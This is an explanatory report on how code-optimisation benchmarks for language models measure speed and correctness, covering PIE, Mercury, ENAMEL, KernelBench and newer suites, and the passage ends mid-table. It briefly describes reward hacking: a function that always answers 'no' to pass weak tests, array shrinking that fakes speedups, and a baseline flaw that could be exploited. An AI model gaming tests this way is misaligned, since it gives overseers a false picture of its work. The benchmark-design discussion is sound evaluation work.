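# Code-optimisation benchmarks for language models, and how they differ from contests between programs

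## What a code-optimisation benchmark measures

A code-optimisation benchmark is a set of programming tasks that tests how well a language model can make code run faster without changing what the code computes. In most of these benchmarks, the model receives a working but slow program and submits an edited version. In others, it receives only a problem statement and writes the program itself. Evaluators then check that the submission gives correct results and measure how long it takes to run. The tasks range from single functions to complete scientific applications.

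Better-known coding benchmarks measure whether a model can repair code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each task, the model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the code from before anyone dealt with it, and must write a patch (a file of edits). Some tests fail on the old code and pass on correctly repaired code, while others pass on both and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). A patch that passes every test resolves the task, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. Speed doesn't affect the score, so a patch that fixes a bug but doubles the running time scores the same as one that fixes it and halves the running time.

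An optimisation task starts with working code. The tests pass before the model starts and must still pass when it finishes, which Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) call pass-to-pass in *SWE-FFICIENCY*. This avoids one weakness of repair benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that pass only if the solution uses a function name absent from the bug report. Tests that the original program already passes cannot have that fault, although they may still check too little. However, measuring speed is less certain than checking whether tests pass. A test result is usually the same every time, but running times fluctuate with processor scheduling and the state of the machine's memory, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably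 Measuring Coding Agents?*

### The parts of a task

Every optimisation task needs a baseline, a workload, correctness tests, a timing rule and a score. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 32 such tasks from scientific software. In one of them, the baseline, meaning the unoptimised program that new versions are timed against, is SU2, a simulator of fluid flow. The workload, meaning the inputs and operations that are timed, is a simulation of air moving past a wing section, with 250 iterations on a mesh of 10,216 elements. The correctness tests require a new version to complete all 250 iterations, write five full snapshots of the flow and agree with reference solutions. The timing rule counts the solver's running time but not compilation time. The score is the fraction of the baseline's running time that the new version saves, or zero if any check fails.

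Designers disagree about whether the same tests should measure speed and check correctness. Ma and colleagues keep the two apart because programmers write ordinary tests to run quickly, and such tests often miss the slow part of a program. For each of their 498 tasks, they wrote a workload script by hand to measure speed and used the project's own tests to check correctness. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 102 tasks from 10 code bases, instead uses generated performance tests that both time the code and compare its output with the original's.

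A program's output can be correct without being identical to the expected output. If the program adds the same numbers in a different order, for example, rounding can change the last digits of the sum. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires whole numbers to match exactly but allows a small tolerance for decimals. It also generates the test inputs from a secret random seed, so that a model cannot store the answers in its program. Liu and colleagues let the model run a public test any number of times, then score the final version with a private test, typically on four inputs.

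A timing rule must specify where the clock starts and stops and how many runs count. Budanaz and colleagues run each program once to warm up the machine, then time several more runs and divide the baseline's median time by the new version's. They count a difference only if a statistical test on the ranked times gives a p-value below 0.1. Otherwise, they treat the new version as neither faster nor slower.

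### Better algorithms and constant-factor gains

Suppose the baseline is a function that checks whether a list contains duplicates by comparing every item with every later item. A list of *n* items without duplicates takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 49,995,000 for 10,000 items. A programmer can replace this method with a hash set, a data structure that files each item under a number computed from its contents. Checking whether an item is in the set takes about the same time however many items the set holds. The new function goes through the list once, looking up each item before adding it, so 10,000 items need about 10,000 lookups.

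| Items in the list | Comparisons, pair by pair | Lookups, hash set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 |

The gain grows with the input, which is a sign of a better algorithm. If a programmer instead keeps the pairwise method and splits the work over four processor cores, the program can be at most four times faster, whether it handles a hundred items or a million. This is called a constant-factor gain, and a fourfold one is a good result if nobody knows a better algorithm.

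The ratios in the table are based on operation counts, but a lookup takes longer than a comparison because the program has to compute the item's hash first. If one lookup took as long as ten comparisons, the hash set would be about 500 times faster at 10,000 items. On a list of ten items it would be slower, because its lookups would take as long as 100 comparisons and the other method needs only 45. A benchmark that times one small input could therefore favour the method that is slower on large lists. Budanaz and colleagues time each program on inputs of several sizes for a similar reason. In Accelerate Bench, the private inputs are often larger than the public ones, so a change that helps only on small inputs earns less.

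The contents of the workload matter too. If the first two items of every list were equal, the pairwise function would stop after one comparison, and the hash set could not improve on it. If no list contained a duplicate, a function that always answered "no" would be correct on every list, and no other function could be faster. Correctness tests therefore have to include lists with duplicates and lists without, to prevent this kind of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the work.

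How much the rest of the program matters depends on which code the benchmark times. If the duplicate check takes 5 seconds of a 10-second program, making it instantaneous would only double the whole program's speed. Liu and colleagues time whole workflows, so an improvement to one routine counts only in proportion to that routine's share of the total running time.

### Speedup and runtime saved

Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new program's running time. If the old program takes 10 seconds and the new one takes 5, the speedup is 2×. A value below 1× means the new program is slower.

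The share of runtime saved is 1 minus the ratio of new time to old time, or equivalently 1 minus 1/speedup. A speedup of 1.2× saves about 17% of the running time, 2× saves 50%, 10× saves 90% and 100× saves 99%. Because speedup has no upper limit, one very large result can dominate a total. The share saved can't exceed 100%, and the first doubling of speed counts for as much as all further improvement combined. By this measure, replacing pairwise comparison with a hash set scores 99.8% at a speedup of 500× and 99.98% at 5,000×, so a tenfold difference in speedup changes the score by only 0.18 percentage points.

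The share of running time saved is the more natural measure for someone waiting on one job, since going from 10× to 100× removes only another 9% of the original wait. Someone who runs the same job all day on a fixed set of machines would more naturally use speedup, because they can finish ten times as many jobs at 100× as at 10×.

### Three averages

A benchmark has many tasks but usually has one published score, so its designers have to choose an average. For three tasks with speedups of 1, 1 and 10, the arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, or 4. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, or 2.15. The harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals (1 + 1 + 0.1), or 1.43.

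The harmonic mean is the speedup of the whole set when every program starts with the same runtime. If each of the three programs first took 10 seconds, the total falls from 30 seconds to 21, and 30/21 is 1.43. The average share of runtime saved gives the same figure. The savings are 0%, 0% and 90%, which average 30%, and 1/(1 − 0.3) is also 1.43. Liu and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in general when failed and slower submissions count as 1×, so ranking by average runtime saved gives the same order as ranking by harmonic-mean speedup.

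The arithmetic mean is hard to defend for speedups. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes a case in which it makes a new system appear 2.6 times faster than the old one, but 2.6 times slower if the ratios are inverted. This can happen with just two programs, if one runs five times faster on the new system and the other five times slower. The speedups are then 5 and 0.2, and their arithmetic mean is 2.6 whichever system is the baseline, while their geometric mean is 1.

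Researchers disagree about whether to average speedups with the geometric or the harmonic mean. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) argues that the choice should depend on which changes ought to count equally. For a suite of benchmark programs with no natural weights, he recommends the geometric mean, because doubling the speed of any program then changes the score by the same factor. The means also differ in how much weight they give one large speedup relative to several moderate ones. Making only one of two programs 10× faster scores the same as making both 5.5× faster under the arithmetic mean, about 3.2× under the geometric and about 1.8× under the harmonic.

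Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to average speedups across the tests within each GSO task because the geometric mean can hide a severe slowdown. Speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 10, although one of the two tests now takes ten times as long. Their harmonic mean is about 0.2. Liu and colleagues note that the harmonic mean can still hide a moderate slowdown, since speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5. A designer who wants no test to become slower has to require that separately.

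The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. In Accelerate Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5.5 on average runtime saved, by 67.4% to 59.4%, but Opus leads on the geometric mean, by 3.94× to 3.83×. Three of the Opus runs counted as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them. Opus made up for these with larger speedups in other runs, which the geometric mean weights more heavily.

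### Agents and harnesses

Most recent benchmarks test an agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and runs its commands. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the evaluation harness, the separate software that hands out tasks and grades the results, and notes that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together.

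The harness can greatly affect a model's results. In *ISO-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 80.0% of optimisation tasks from SGLang, software for running language models, when it used a harness called TRAE, and on 26.7% when it used Claude Code. Cui (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, tested seven combinations of model and harness on 12 long tasks and found that changing the harness could materially change the speedups a given model achieved. In Accelerate Bench, the GPT models ran in Codex and all the others in Claude Code, so a difference between the scores of a GPT model and a Claude model is partly due to the harnesses.

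Budanaz and colleagues designed HPCAgent-Bench to separate the effects of different parts of an agent's setup, such as a tool or the harness. They change one part at a time and rerun the same tasks. Of 48 such comparisons, only 6 showed a statistically significant change in speed. The other 42 don't rule out smaller effects, including those of the harness, because with one run per task on 40 tasks the method can detect only differences of at least roughly 1.3× to 2×.

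### Objectives, reference points and rivals

Scores also differ in how many objectives they reward, what they compare a result with, and whether rivals can affect it. A benchmark can combine these properties in any way.

An objective is a quantity that the score rewards. Most code-optimisation benchmarks have one objective, running time, and require the code to be correct. The hash set needs extra memory for up to 10,000 items and the pairwise method does not, but a score based only on running time ignores this difference. Ma and colleagues present speeding up one workload as a foundational skill that an engineer needs before taking on work that balances several objectives.

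In this report, an absolute score compares the new program only with the baseline. A relative score compares it with another solution, usually a reference patch, which is a human expert's optimisation of the same code. If the expert made a program 5× faster and the model made it 1.2× faster, the absolute score is 1.2× and the relative score, using Ma and colleagues' formula, is 1.2/5, or 0.24. Shetty and colleagues count the model as successful if its version reaches at least 95% of the expert version's speed. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) reports the share of tasks on which the model beats the baseline and, separately, the share on which it matches or beats the reference.

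Absolute scores depend heavily on how inefficient the baseline was. If the original duplicate check had sorted the list and then compared neighbours, it would have needed about 130,000 comparisons for 10,000 items, and the same hash-set program would have cut the number of operations by a factor of 13 instead of 5,000. Relative scores remove much of this problem, and Shetty and colleagues found that they also vary less between machines, but they depend on how good the expert was.

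The reference patch stays the same whoever enters, so an entrant's score relative to it does not change when a rival improves. In competitive evaluation, the result depends on the programs or tasks that rivals produce. A timing benchmark can acquire this property through its scoring rule alone, even if the programs never run together. As a check on an earlier version of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores against the best speedup that any of 12 agents had reached on each task. The model Kimi K3 fell from eleventh place to last, largely because it had gained nothing on a task where another agent had reached 89×. In a code arena, programs run together and can act directly against one another. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on such arenas, describes optimisation tasks as both "relatively narrow" in their objectives and solitary, with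 no opponent to anticipate.

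## Writing efficient solutions to small problems

Many early benchmarks of code speed use programs about as long as the duplicate check in the last section. Researchers built these benchmarks from programming contests and practice sites. Contest problems suit this purpose because they have short statements, clear input limits, automatic checks and many published solutions.

Editing tasks start from a slow program, which serves as the baseline. Writing tasks give the model only the problem statement, so evaluators have to compare the model's program with other solutions to the same problem.

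Most of these benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and their published scores, for models such as GPT-4 and Code Llama, are now out of date. Their scoring methods are still relevant because later benchmarks face the same difficulties with noisy timing, inputs that are too easy and programs that never finish.

### Editing slow programs

PIE, short for Performance-Improving Edits, is a widely used editing benchmark. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues built it from CodeNet, a public collection of contest submissions (*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, 2023). Whenever a programmer had two accepted answers to the same problem and the later one ran more than 10% faster, they kept the two as a slow–fast pair. This gave 77,967 pairs of C++ programs for training and 978 for testing. The test pairs come from 41 problems that do not appear in the training set. In one pair, the slow program adds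 the numbers from 1 to *N* in a loop and the fast one computes *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

Ordinary timing proved too unreliable for this comparison. Shypula and colleagues used Hyperfine, a standard timing tool, to compare 500 programs with identical copies of themselves. Every speedup should have been 1×, but the average was 1.12× and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×. On a benchmark that counts any 10% gain as an improvement, a model could therefore succeed without changing the program. The team instead ran the programs in gem5, which simulates a processor in detail, in this case an Intel Skylake chip. A deterministic program takes exactly the same simulated time on every run, and other researchers can reproduce the result without owning the chip. However, simulation is slow, and the dataset took more than 42.8 million simulations even though the team dropped tests that needed over two minutes each.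 The times also come from a simulation of one processor, so speedups on real machines may differ.

The benchmark has three measures:

- The share optimised is the percentage of test programs for which the model's version is correct and at least 10% faster.
- The average speedup covers all the test programs, and a wrong or slower version counts as 1×.
- The share correct is the percentage of versions that pass every test, with a median of 104 tests per problem.

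Counting failures as 1× makes sense for someone who can keep the old program, but it hides how often the model fails. A model that breaks nine programs out of ten and makes the tenth 11 times faster has an average speedup of 2×, the same as a model that doubles the speed of all ten. The share optimised is 10% for the first model and 100% for the second.

The table gives results when each model had eight attempts at every program and only the fastest correct attempt counted. These gains are in addition to those from the compiler's optimisations, which were already switched on.

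| Method | Share optimised | Average speedup | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to improve the program | 21.2% | 1.31× | 98.8% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason first | 43.1% | 1.60× | 91.7% |
| GPT-4, shown similar slow–fast pairs | 76.1% | 3.93× | 95.7% |
| Code Llama 13B, trained on rated pairs | 66.6% | 5.65× | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5, trained on the best pairs and synthetic ones | 87.6% | 6.86× | 95.1% |
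| Programmers' own later versions | 100% | 3.66× | 100% |

When given only an instruction, GPT-4 sped up only about a fifth of the programs. It sped up 76% when the prompt also included the four slow programs from the training set that were most similar to the one being optimised, each with its faster version. Further training on such pairs helped even more. For Code Llama, each fast program in the training data was scored out of ten for how close it came to the best known speed, and the test prompt asked for a ten. This produced large speedups but also many broken programs.

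Comparing the trained GPT-3.5's speedup of 6.86× with the programmers' 3.66× favours the model, because its figure is the best of eight attempts. The human figure is the gain from one of a programmer's answers to a later one, which need not be that programmer's best. With a single attempt, the same model averaged 3.02×, and only 61.6% of its programs were correct. It is fairer to compare the model's best attempts with the fastest human answers in CodeNet. With 40 attempts per program, the model reached 9.64×, against 9.56× for those answers. On these 41 problems, then, a specially trained model had matched the best contestants by 2023, provided that someone could test and time all of its attempts.

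Shypula and colleagues also read 120 of the model's edits to see where the gains came from. About 34% of the changes improved the algorithm, for example by storing the answers to subproblems instead of recomputing them. Another 26% concerned input and output, mostly replacing C++'s usual reading and printing functions with faster ones from C. About 21% changed the data structure, and the rest were small clean-ups. Ten of the 120 programs ran faster because the model had made their arrays smaller. Such a program may fail on a large input that the problem allows but the tests lack, so these speedups may not be genuine.

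### Scoring against human solutions

For writing tasks, the simplest substitute for a baseline is a set of human answers. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, collected 1,889 Python tasks from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They set aside 256 of them for evaluation, with an average of 18.4 human solutions each. Their metric, called Beyond, places the model's running time between the slowest and the fastest human solution:

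score = (slowest human time − model's time) / (slowest human time − fastest human time)

A program scores 1 if it is at least as fast as the fastest human solution. It scores 0 if it fails any test or is no faster than the slowest human solution. Beyond is the average score over all tasks and attempts.

Du and colleagues describe this score as a percentile, but the formula can give a very different number. Suppose five human solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 300 milliseconds and the model's program takes 200. The model beats one of the five, which puts it at the 20th percentile, but its score is (300 − 200)/(300 − 100), or 50%. If the slowest human solution took 1,100 milliseconds instead, the score would be 90%, although the model would still beat only that solution. The two measures agree only if human running times are evenly spread, which Du and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

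Their main finding was that leading code models of the time passed about 65% of the tasks but scored below 50% on Beyond. The two scores would be equal only if every correct program were at least as fast as the fastest human solution, so some gap was likely. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, 67.0% of attempts were correct and Beyond was 48.5%. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that its correct programs lay, on average, 72% of the way from the slowest human time to the fastest. Training the model to prefer the faster of two solutions to the same task narrowed the gap and raised its Beyond score to 66.5%. Training it only to imitate the fastest solutions lowered the score to 38.3%, mainly because more of its programs failed.

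*EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) compares models' programs with a single strong human solution to each problem instead of a range of solutions. Its 1,000 problems come from LeetCode, and the human solutions are adapted from the top-rated answers on the site's forum. The main metric, normalised execution time, is the running time of the model's program divided by that of the human solution, so lower is better. GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the human solutions on average and 13.89 times as long in the worst case. All 42 models tested produced slower code than the human solutions.

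This metric covers only the problems that a model solved, which favours weak models. StarCoder2-15B had the best average, 2.59, but solved just 0.7% of the problems, and those were probably easy. GPT-4 Turbo solved 65.4% and averaged 3.19. When Huang and colleagues restricted the comparison to 210 problems that all seven commercial models had solved, the averages ranged only from 3.05 to 3.27, so the benchmark hardly separated those models on speed. The average run lasted less than 0.4 seconds, so such a uniform factor of three might also reflect some fixed overhead that all the generated programs shared and the human solutions avoided.

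### Inputs that expose slow code

A slow algorithm can look fast if the test inputs are too easy. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, give the example of searching for a short string inside a long one. The obvious method tries every starting position and compares letters until it meets a mismatch. In random text the mismatch usually comes at once, so the running time is roughly proportional to the text's length. When nearly all the letters are the same, the mismatch comes late, and the running time grows with the product of the two strings' lengths. Mercury and EffiBench both used GPT models to write their test-input generators, and Qiu and colleagues found that the resulting inputs were mostly random.

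*Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) made the search for hard inputs systematic. Its benchmark, EvalPerf, takes short Python problems from two older collections. For each problem, the researchers had a language model analyse what makes a solution slow and then write an input generator with an adjustable scale. For a function that tests whether a number is prime, the generator returns large primes, because half of all numbers are even and the function stops at once on those. The researchers then doubled the scale until some correct solution took more than 20 seconds or used more than 16 gigabytes of memory.

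They kept a problem only if its solutions needed more than 10,000 processor instructions and fell into at least four clearly different speed groups. With the test inputs from an earlier project, 25 problems met both conditions, compared with 121 with the new inputs. Most of the 121 had therefore looked unsuitable for measuring speed only because the earlier inputs were too small or too easy.

EvalPerf also replaces time with a count of the instructions the processor executes, which barely varies between runs. Counting instructions takes much less computation than simulating a processor, but it misses some real differences, such as time spent waiting for data from memory. Liu, Xie and colleagues score a program by ranking it against correct solutions they had sampled from 21 open models. Suppose 20% of those solutions fall in the slowest group, 50% in the middle group and 30% in the fastest.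 A new program that beats the slowest member of the middle group, but not the slowest member of the fastest group, scores 70%. One enormous speedup cannot dominate such a score, and rival programs cannot affect it because the comparison programs stay fixed.

GPT-4 scored about 90, DeepSeek-Coder 33B about 85 and Code Llama 70B about 79, and each score was almost the same on four computers. Larger models wrote more reliable code, but not always faster code. In 12 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the larger one did better on speed in seven and worse by more than 1% in four. Telling a model to write a fast implementation did not consistently help and often made its answers less correct. Each pair of models was compared only on problems that both had solved, so that correctness would not distort the results. This avoids the advantage that EffiBench's main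 table gives to weak models.

### Programs that time out

Some programs will not finish on hard inputs in any reasonable time, so the evaluator has to stop them and knows only that their true running time is longer than the limit. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. If the evaluator records the limit as the running time, a program that would have run for an hour, or forever, looks only moderately slow.

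Qiu and colleagues designed their benchmark, ENAMEL, to avoid this. It contains 142 problems from HumanEval, an older set of short Python exercises. For each problem, a human expert wrote the fastest solution they could find, along with generators for difficult inputs. Every program first runs on small inputs that check correctness, then on three levels of increasingly large inputs, all with the same time limit. For Fibonacci numbers, the largest *n* is 10 in the correctness check and 30, 9,000 and 10,000 at the three levels. If the benchmark used only the largest inputs, moderately slow and extremely slow programs would all time out and score the same.

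The time limit is twice the expert solution's time on its slowest test. At each level, the score is

(time limit − program's time) / (time limit − expert's time)

where both times come from the slowest test at that level. A program that reaches the limit scores 0 there and at all later levels, however long it would really have taken. The levels have weights of 3, 3 and 4. In the following invented example, the expert's slowest time is 1 second, so the limit is 2 seconds.

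| Level | Weight | Expert's time | Program's time | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1.5/1.8 = 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 s | 1.4 s | 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.0 s | stopped at 2.0 s | 0 |

The program's score is (3 × 0.83 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0)/10, or 0.37. If the evaluator had treated 2 seconds as the true time at level 3, the program would have seemed half as fast as the expert's. A program that gives a wrong answer scores 0 overall. ENAMEL's published metric, eff@*k*, is the expected score of the best of *k* attempts, averaged over the problems.

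GPT-4's eff@1 was 0.454, although 83.1% of its programs were correct. The scale is much stricter than a ratio of running speeds, since a program that takes 1.5 times as long as the expert's on the slowest test loses half the points for that level. HumanEval's own human-written solutions scored 0.455, so GPT-4 did about as well as the ordinary answers supplied with the problems, and both were far behind a specialist who had tried to write the fastest code possible.

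Qiu and colleagues also separated problems that need a better algorithm from those that need a better implementation of the same one. On 20 algorithm problems, ChatGPT scored 0.120 with one attempt and 0.483 with 100, even though it found a correct program for 95% of them within 100 attempts. On 75 implementation problems, its score rose from 0.337 to 0.633. One of these is to count the uppercase vowels at even positions in a string. Models rarely found the fast solution, which uses a built-in Python function for translating characters instead of a loop.

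### Speed, correctness and newer models

By 2024, it seemed that models could make programs faster only by getting more of them wrong. *ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and colleagues, 2024) tested Python optimisation both by editing a program and by writing one from a description. It found that no existing method made programs more efficient without losing correctness. Further training and feedback from running the code helped to preserve correctness, while prompts in natural language often improved efficiency more. The PIE results fit this pattern. With one attempt and a bare instruction, GPT-3.5 achieved an average speedup of 1.20×, and 80.7% of its programs were correct. After training, the average speedup rose to 3.02×, but the share of correct programs fell to 61.6%.

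Later evidence shows that this trade-off is avoidable. In *ECO*, Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) developed a prompting method that gives the model information about what is probably making a program slow. They first had a reasoning model explain, for 4,085 of PIE's training pairs, why the fast version was faster. For each new program, hand-written rules check its structure for known faults, such as a recursive function that keeps solving the same subproblem. A separate search finds explanations from the training pairs with similar faults. The model receives the detected faults and these explanations along with the code.

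The researchers tested this on 255 slow programs from PIE and 300 from Codeforces, a contest website, and counted the best of five attempts. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025.

| Programs | Prompt | Share optimised | Average speedup | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Instruction only | 36.1% | 1.99× | 95.3% |
| PIE | With diagnosis | 84.7% | 7.81× | 97.3% |
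| Codeforces | Instruction only | 7.3% | 1.41× | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | With diagnosis | 42.1% | 4.55× | 73.7% |

Speed and correctness rose together on both sets. The correctness checks were lighter than in the original PIE, with 10 tests per program, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. The method also depends on the model's ability. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the smallest model in the study, became less accurate when it received the diagnosis. The results suggest that o4-mini could already write much faster code but often failed to identify what needed changing. The explanations came from PIE's training set, which probably helped more on PIE than it would elsewhere, but the Codeforces gains show that the advice also helps with other problems.

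EffiBench-X extends EffiBench from Python to six languages. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that models tested on it "consistently underperform human experts in efficiency". The gaps were larger in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript, so benchmarks that use only Python may understate the shortfall. Developers still use the older tests. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a new coding model on Mercury's 256 tasks and describes its results as strong.

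The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than o4-mini, so its scores are a poor guide to what they can do. Evidence about them comes from larger tasks. To reach its high score in Accelerate Bench, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find the slow code in scientific software as well as rewrite it. A model that can do this is unlikely to struggle with a 15-line function as GPT-4 did. The Accelerate Bench scores don't show whether it can match the best human solutions to contest problems.

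### What contest problems leave out

The human solutions in EffiBench average 14.6 lines, so a model can read a whole contest program at once. In a large application, an engineer usually begins by profiling, which means running the program with a tool that records where the time goes. The slow part may be a function that takes little time per call but that code elsewhere in the application calls a million times. Kim and colleagues found that diagnosis, or finding the cause of the slowness, can be the harder half of the work even in short programs. Contest benchmarks test diagnosis only in its easiest form, and writing tasks barely test it because there is no existing program to diagnose.

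A contest program also stands alone. It reads an input, prints an answer and stops, so a model can replace every data structure or rewrite the program from scratch without breaking other code. In a large codebase, other functions may rely on the order of a list, a particular error message or being able to call the same function from several threads. A faster version has to preserve all of this, including undocumented behaviour, and benchmarks built from real repositories test directly whether it does.

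Fast solutions to contest problems are also public, unlike those for an old private codebase, so it is hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. PIE excludes its test problems from its own training set, but a model may have seen them in earlier training. Du and colleagues warn that a model that has already seen Mercury's tasks may get a misleading score.

Finally, the evaluators fix the conditions under which the program runs. Shypula and colleagues compiled every C++ program with the same compiler version and optimisation setting, and simulated one type of processor. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes many of the choices that performance engineers make, such as changing the compiler settings, linking a faster mathematical library, spreading the work over several cores or moving it to a graphics processor. For numerical software, those choices can affect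 speed more than how any single function is written.

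## Speeding up GPU kernels and numerical routines

A GPU, or graphics processor, contains thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. A GPU kernel is a program that runs on those units and carries out one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Training or running an AI model mostly means running a fairly small number of kernels over and over, so their speed largely determines how many GPUs the work needs and for how long. If a training run costs $10 million and one kernel takes 40% of the GPU time, making that kernel twice as fast would cut the total time by 20% and save about $2 million.

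Fast kernels are hard to write because the best design depends on the chip. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for a central step of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer. Its second version lost 47% of its hardware utilisation when moved from NVIDIA's A100 chip to the newer H100, and engineers wrote a third version for the H100 with a different algorithm.

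### KernelBench and fast_p

KernelBench tests whether language models can do this work. Its 250 tasks use PyTorch, a Python library in which researchers write AI models. The language model receives a short PyTorch program, along with the sizes of its inputs, and must return a version that computes the same result faster. It decides which operations to replace with kernels of its own. The tasks have three levels:

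- Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication.
- Level 2 has 100 tasks with several operations in sequence.
- Level 3 has 50 complete networks, such as the image-recognition network AlexNet.

The baseline is the original PyTorch program, which makes Level 1 difficult because PyTorch already uses kernels tuned by specialists for many single operations. Level 2 leaves more room for improvement because PyTorch normally runs each operation as a separate kernel, which reads its input from the GPU's large, slow memory and writes its result back there. Fusing several operations into one kernel lets the GPU carry them out while the numbers are still in its small, fast memory. PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, can do some of this fusion automatically.

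Ouyang and colleagues check each answer on five random inputs and time it over repeated runs. Their score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the model's program is correct and more than *p* times faster than the baseline:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct program and a speedup above *p*) / (all tasks)

Here is the calculation for five invented kernels.

| Kernel | Correct | Speedup | Counts for fast_0 | Counts for fast_1 | Counts for fast_2 |
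|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5× | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | 1.0× | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | 1.3× | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | 4.0× | yes | yes | yes |
| E | no | 9.0× | no | no | no |
| Score | | | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Because every correct program has a speedup above zero, fast_0 is the share of correct answers. Kernel B only equals the baseline, so it does not count towards fast_1. If kernel D were 40 times faster instead of four, none of these three scores would change, so one extreme result cannot dominate them as it can an average. But fast_1 counts a 1% gain and a 40-fold gain equally, and does not measure how slow the slow kernels are.

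At the launch in February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on only a minority of tasks.

| Model and method | fast_1, Level 1 | fast_1, Level 2 | fast_1, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1, one attempt | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1, ten rounds with feedback | 43% | 72% | 18% |

Many of the programs failed to compile, crashed or gave wrong results. In the last row, R1 was given the error messages and profiling results after each attempt and could then revise its program. At every level, it beat PyTorch on at least twice as many tasks as it had with one attempt. Making many independent attempts also helped on some tasks. With 100 attempts per task, DeepSeek V3 raised its Level 2 score from 4% to 37%, but it never produced a correct program for 34 of the convolution tasks in Level 1.

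The choice of baseline affected even these early results. R1's Level 1 score rose from 12% to 38% when measured against torch.compile instead of ordinary PyTorch. The compiler adds a small overhead to every run, which can outweigh its benefits on tiny tasks. On Level 3, where fusion can help more, the same change lowered o1's score from 12% to 4%.

One of the largest speedups, 13×, was on multiplying a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its main diagonal, but the PyTorch program treated it as a full matrix. The model's kernel skipped the zeros and multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number, which takes 1/*n* as many multiplications when the diagonal matrix has *n* rows. This is an algorithmic improvement, but it was possible only because the baseline did so much unnecessary work.

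### KernelBench with a stronger baseline

Many of the original tasks were too small to time fairly. Starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, however little work it does. If starting takes 10 microseconds and the calculation takes 2, a kernel that halves the calculation time reduces the total only from 12 to 11 microseconds, a speedup of 1.09× instead of 2×. For *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the tasks in Levels 1 and 2, aiming for each to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100.

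A more serious problem was that PyTorch was not running at full speed. NVIDIA's recent chips have units called Tensor Cores that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. They can process 32-bit numbers in a format called TF32, which drops some digits. PyTorch uses TF32 for all matrix multiplications if the programmer changes one setting, but KernelBench left that setting off. A model could therefore get a large speedup by calling NVIDIA's standard multiplication library with TF32 switched on, without writing a better kernel.

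*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched TF32 on for the baseline and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. The team tested seven models on NVIDIA's H200 in May 2026, giving each model five attempts per task and counting the fastest correct one. GPT-5.5's kernels had a geometric-mean speedup of 1.43× under the old rules. Under the new rules the figure was 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch, and no model averaged more than 1× at any level.

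The table shows the results under the new rules for four of the seven models. The speedup is the geometric mean over the tasks the model solved, while fast_1 is calculated over all tasks.

| Model | Level 1: speedup, fast_1 | Level 2: speedup, fast_1 | Level 3: speedup, fast_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90×, 52% | 0.85×, 65% | 0.92×, 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84×, 47% | 0.73×, 63% | 0.86×, 38% |
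| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53×, 34% | 0.62×, 59% | 0.63×, 24% |
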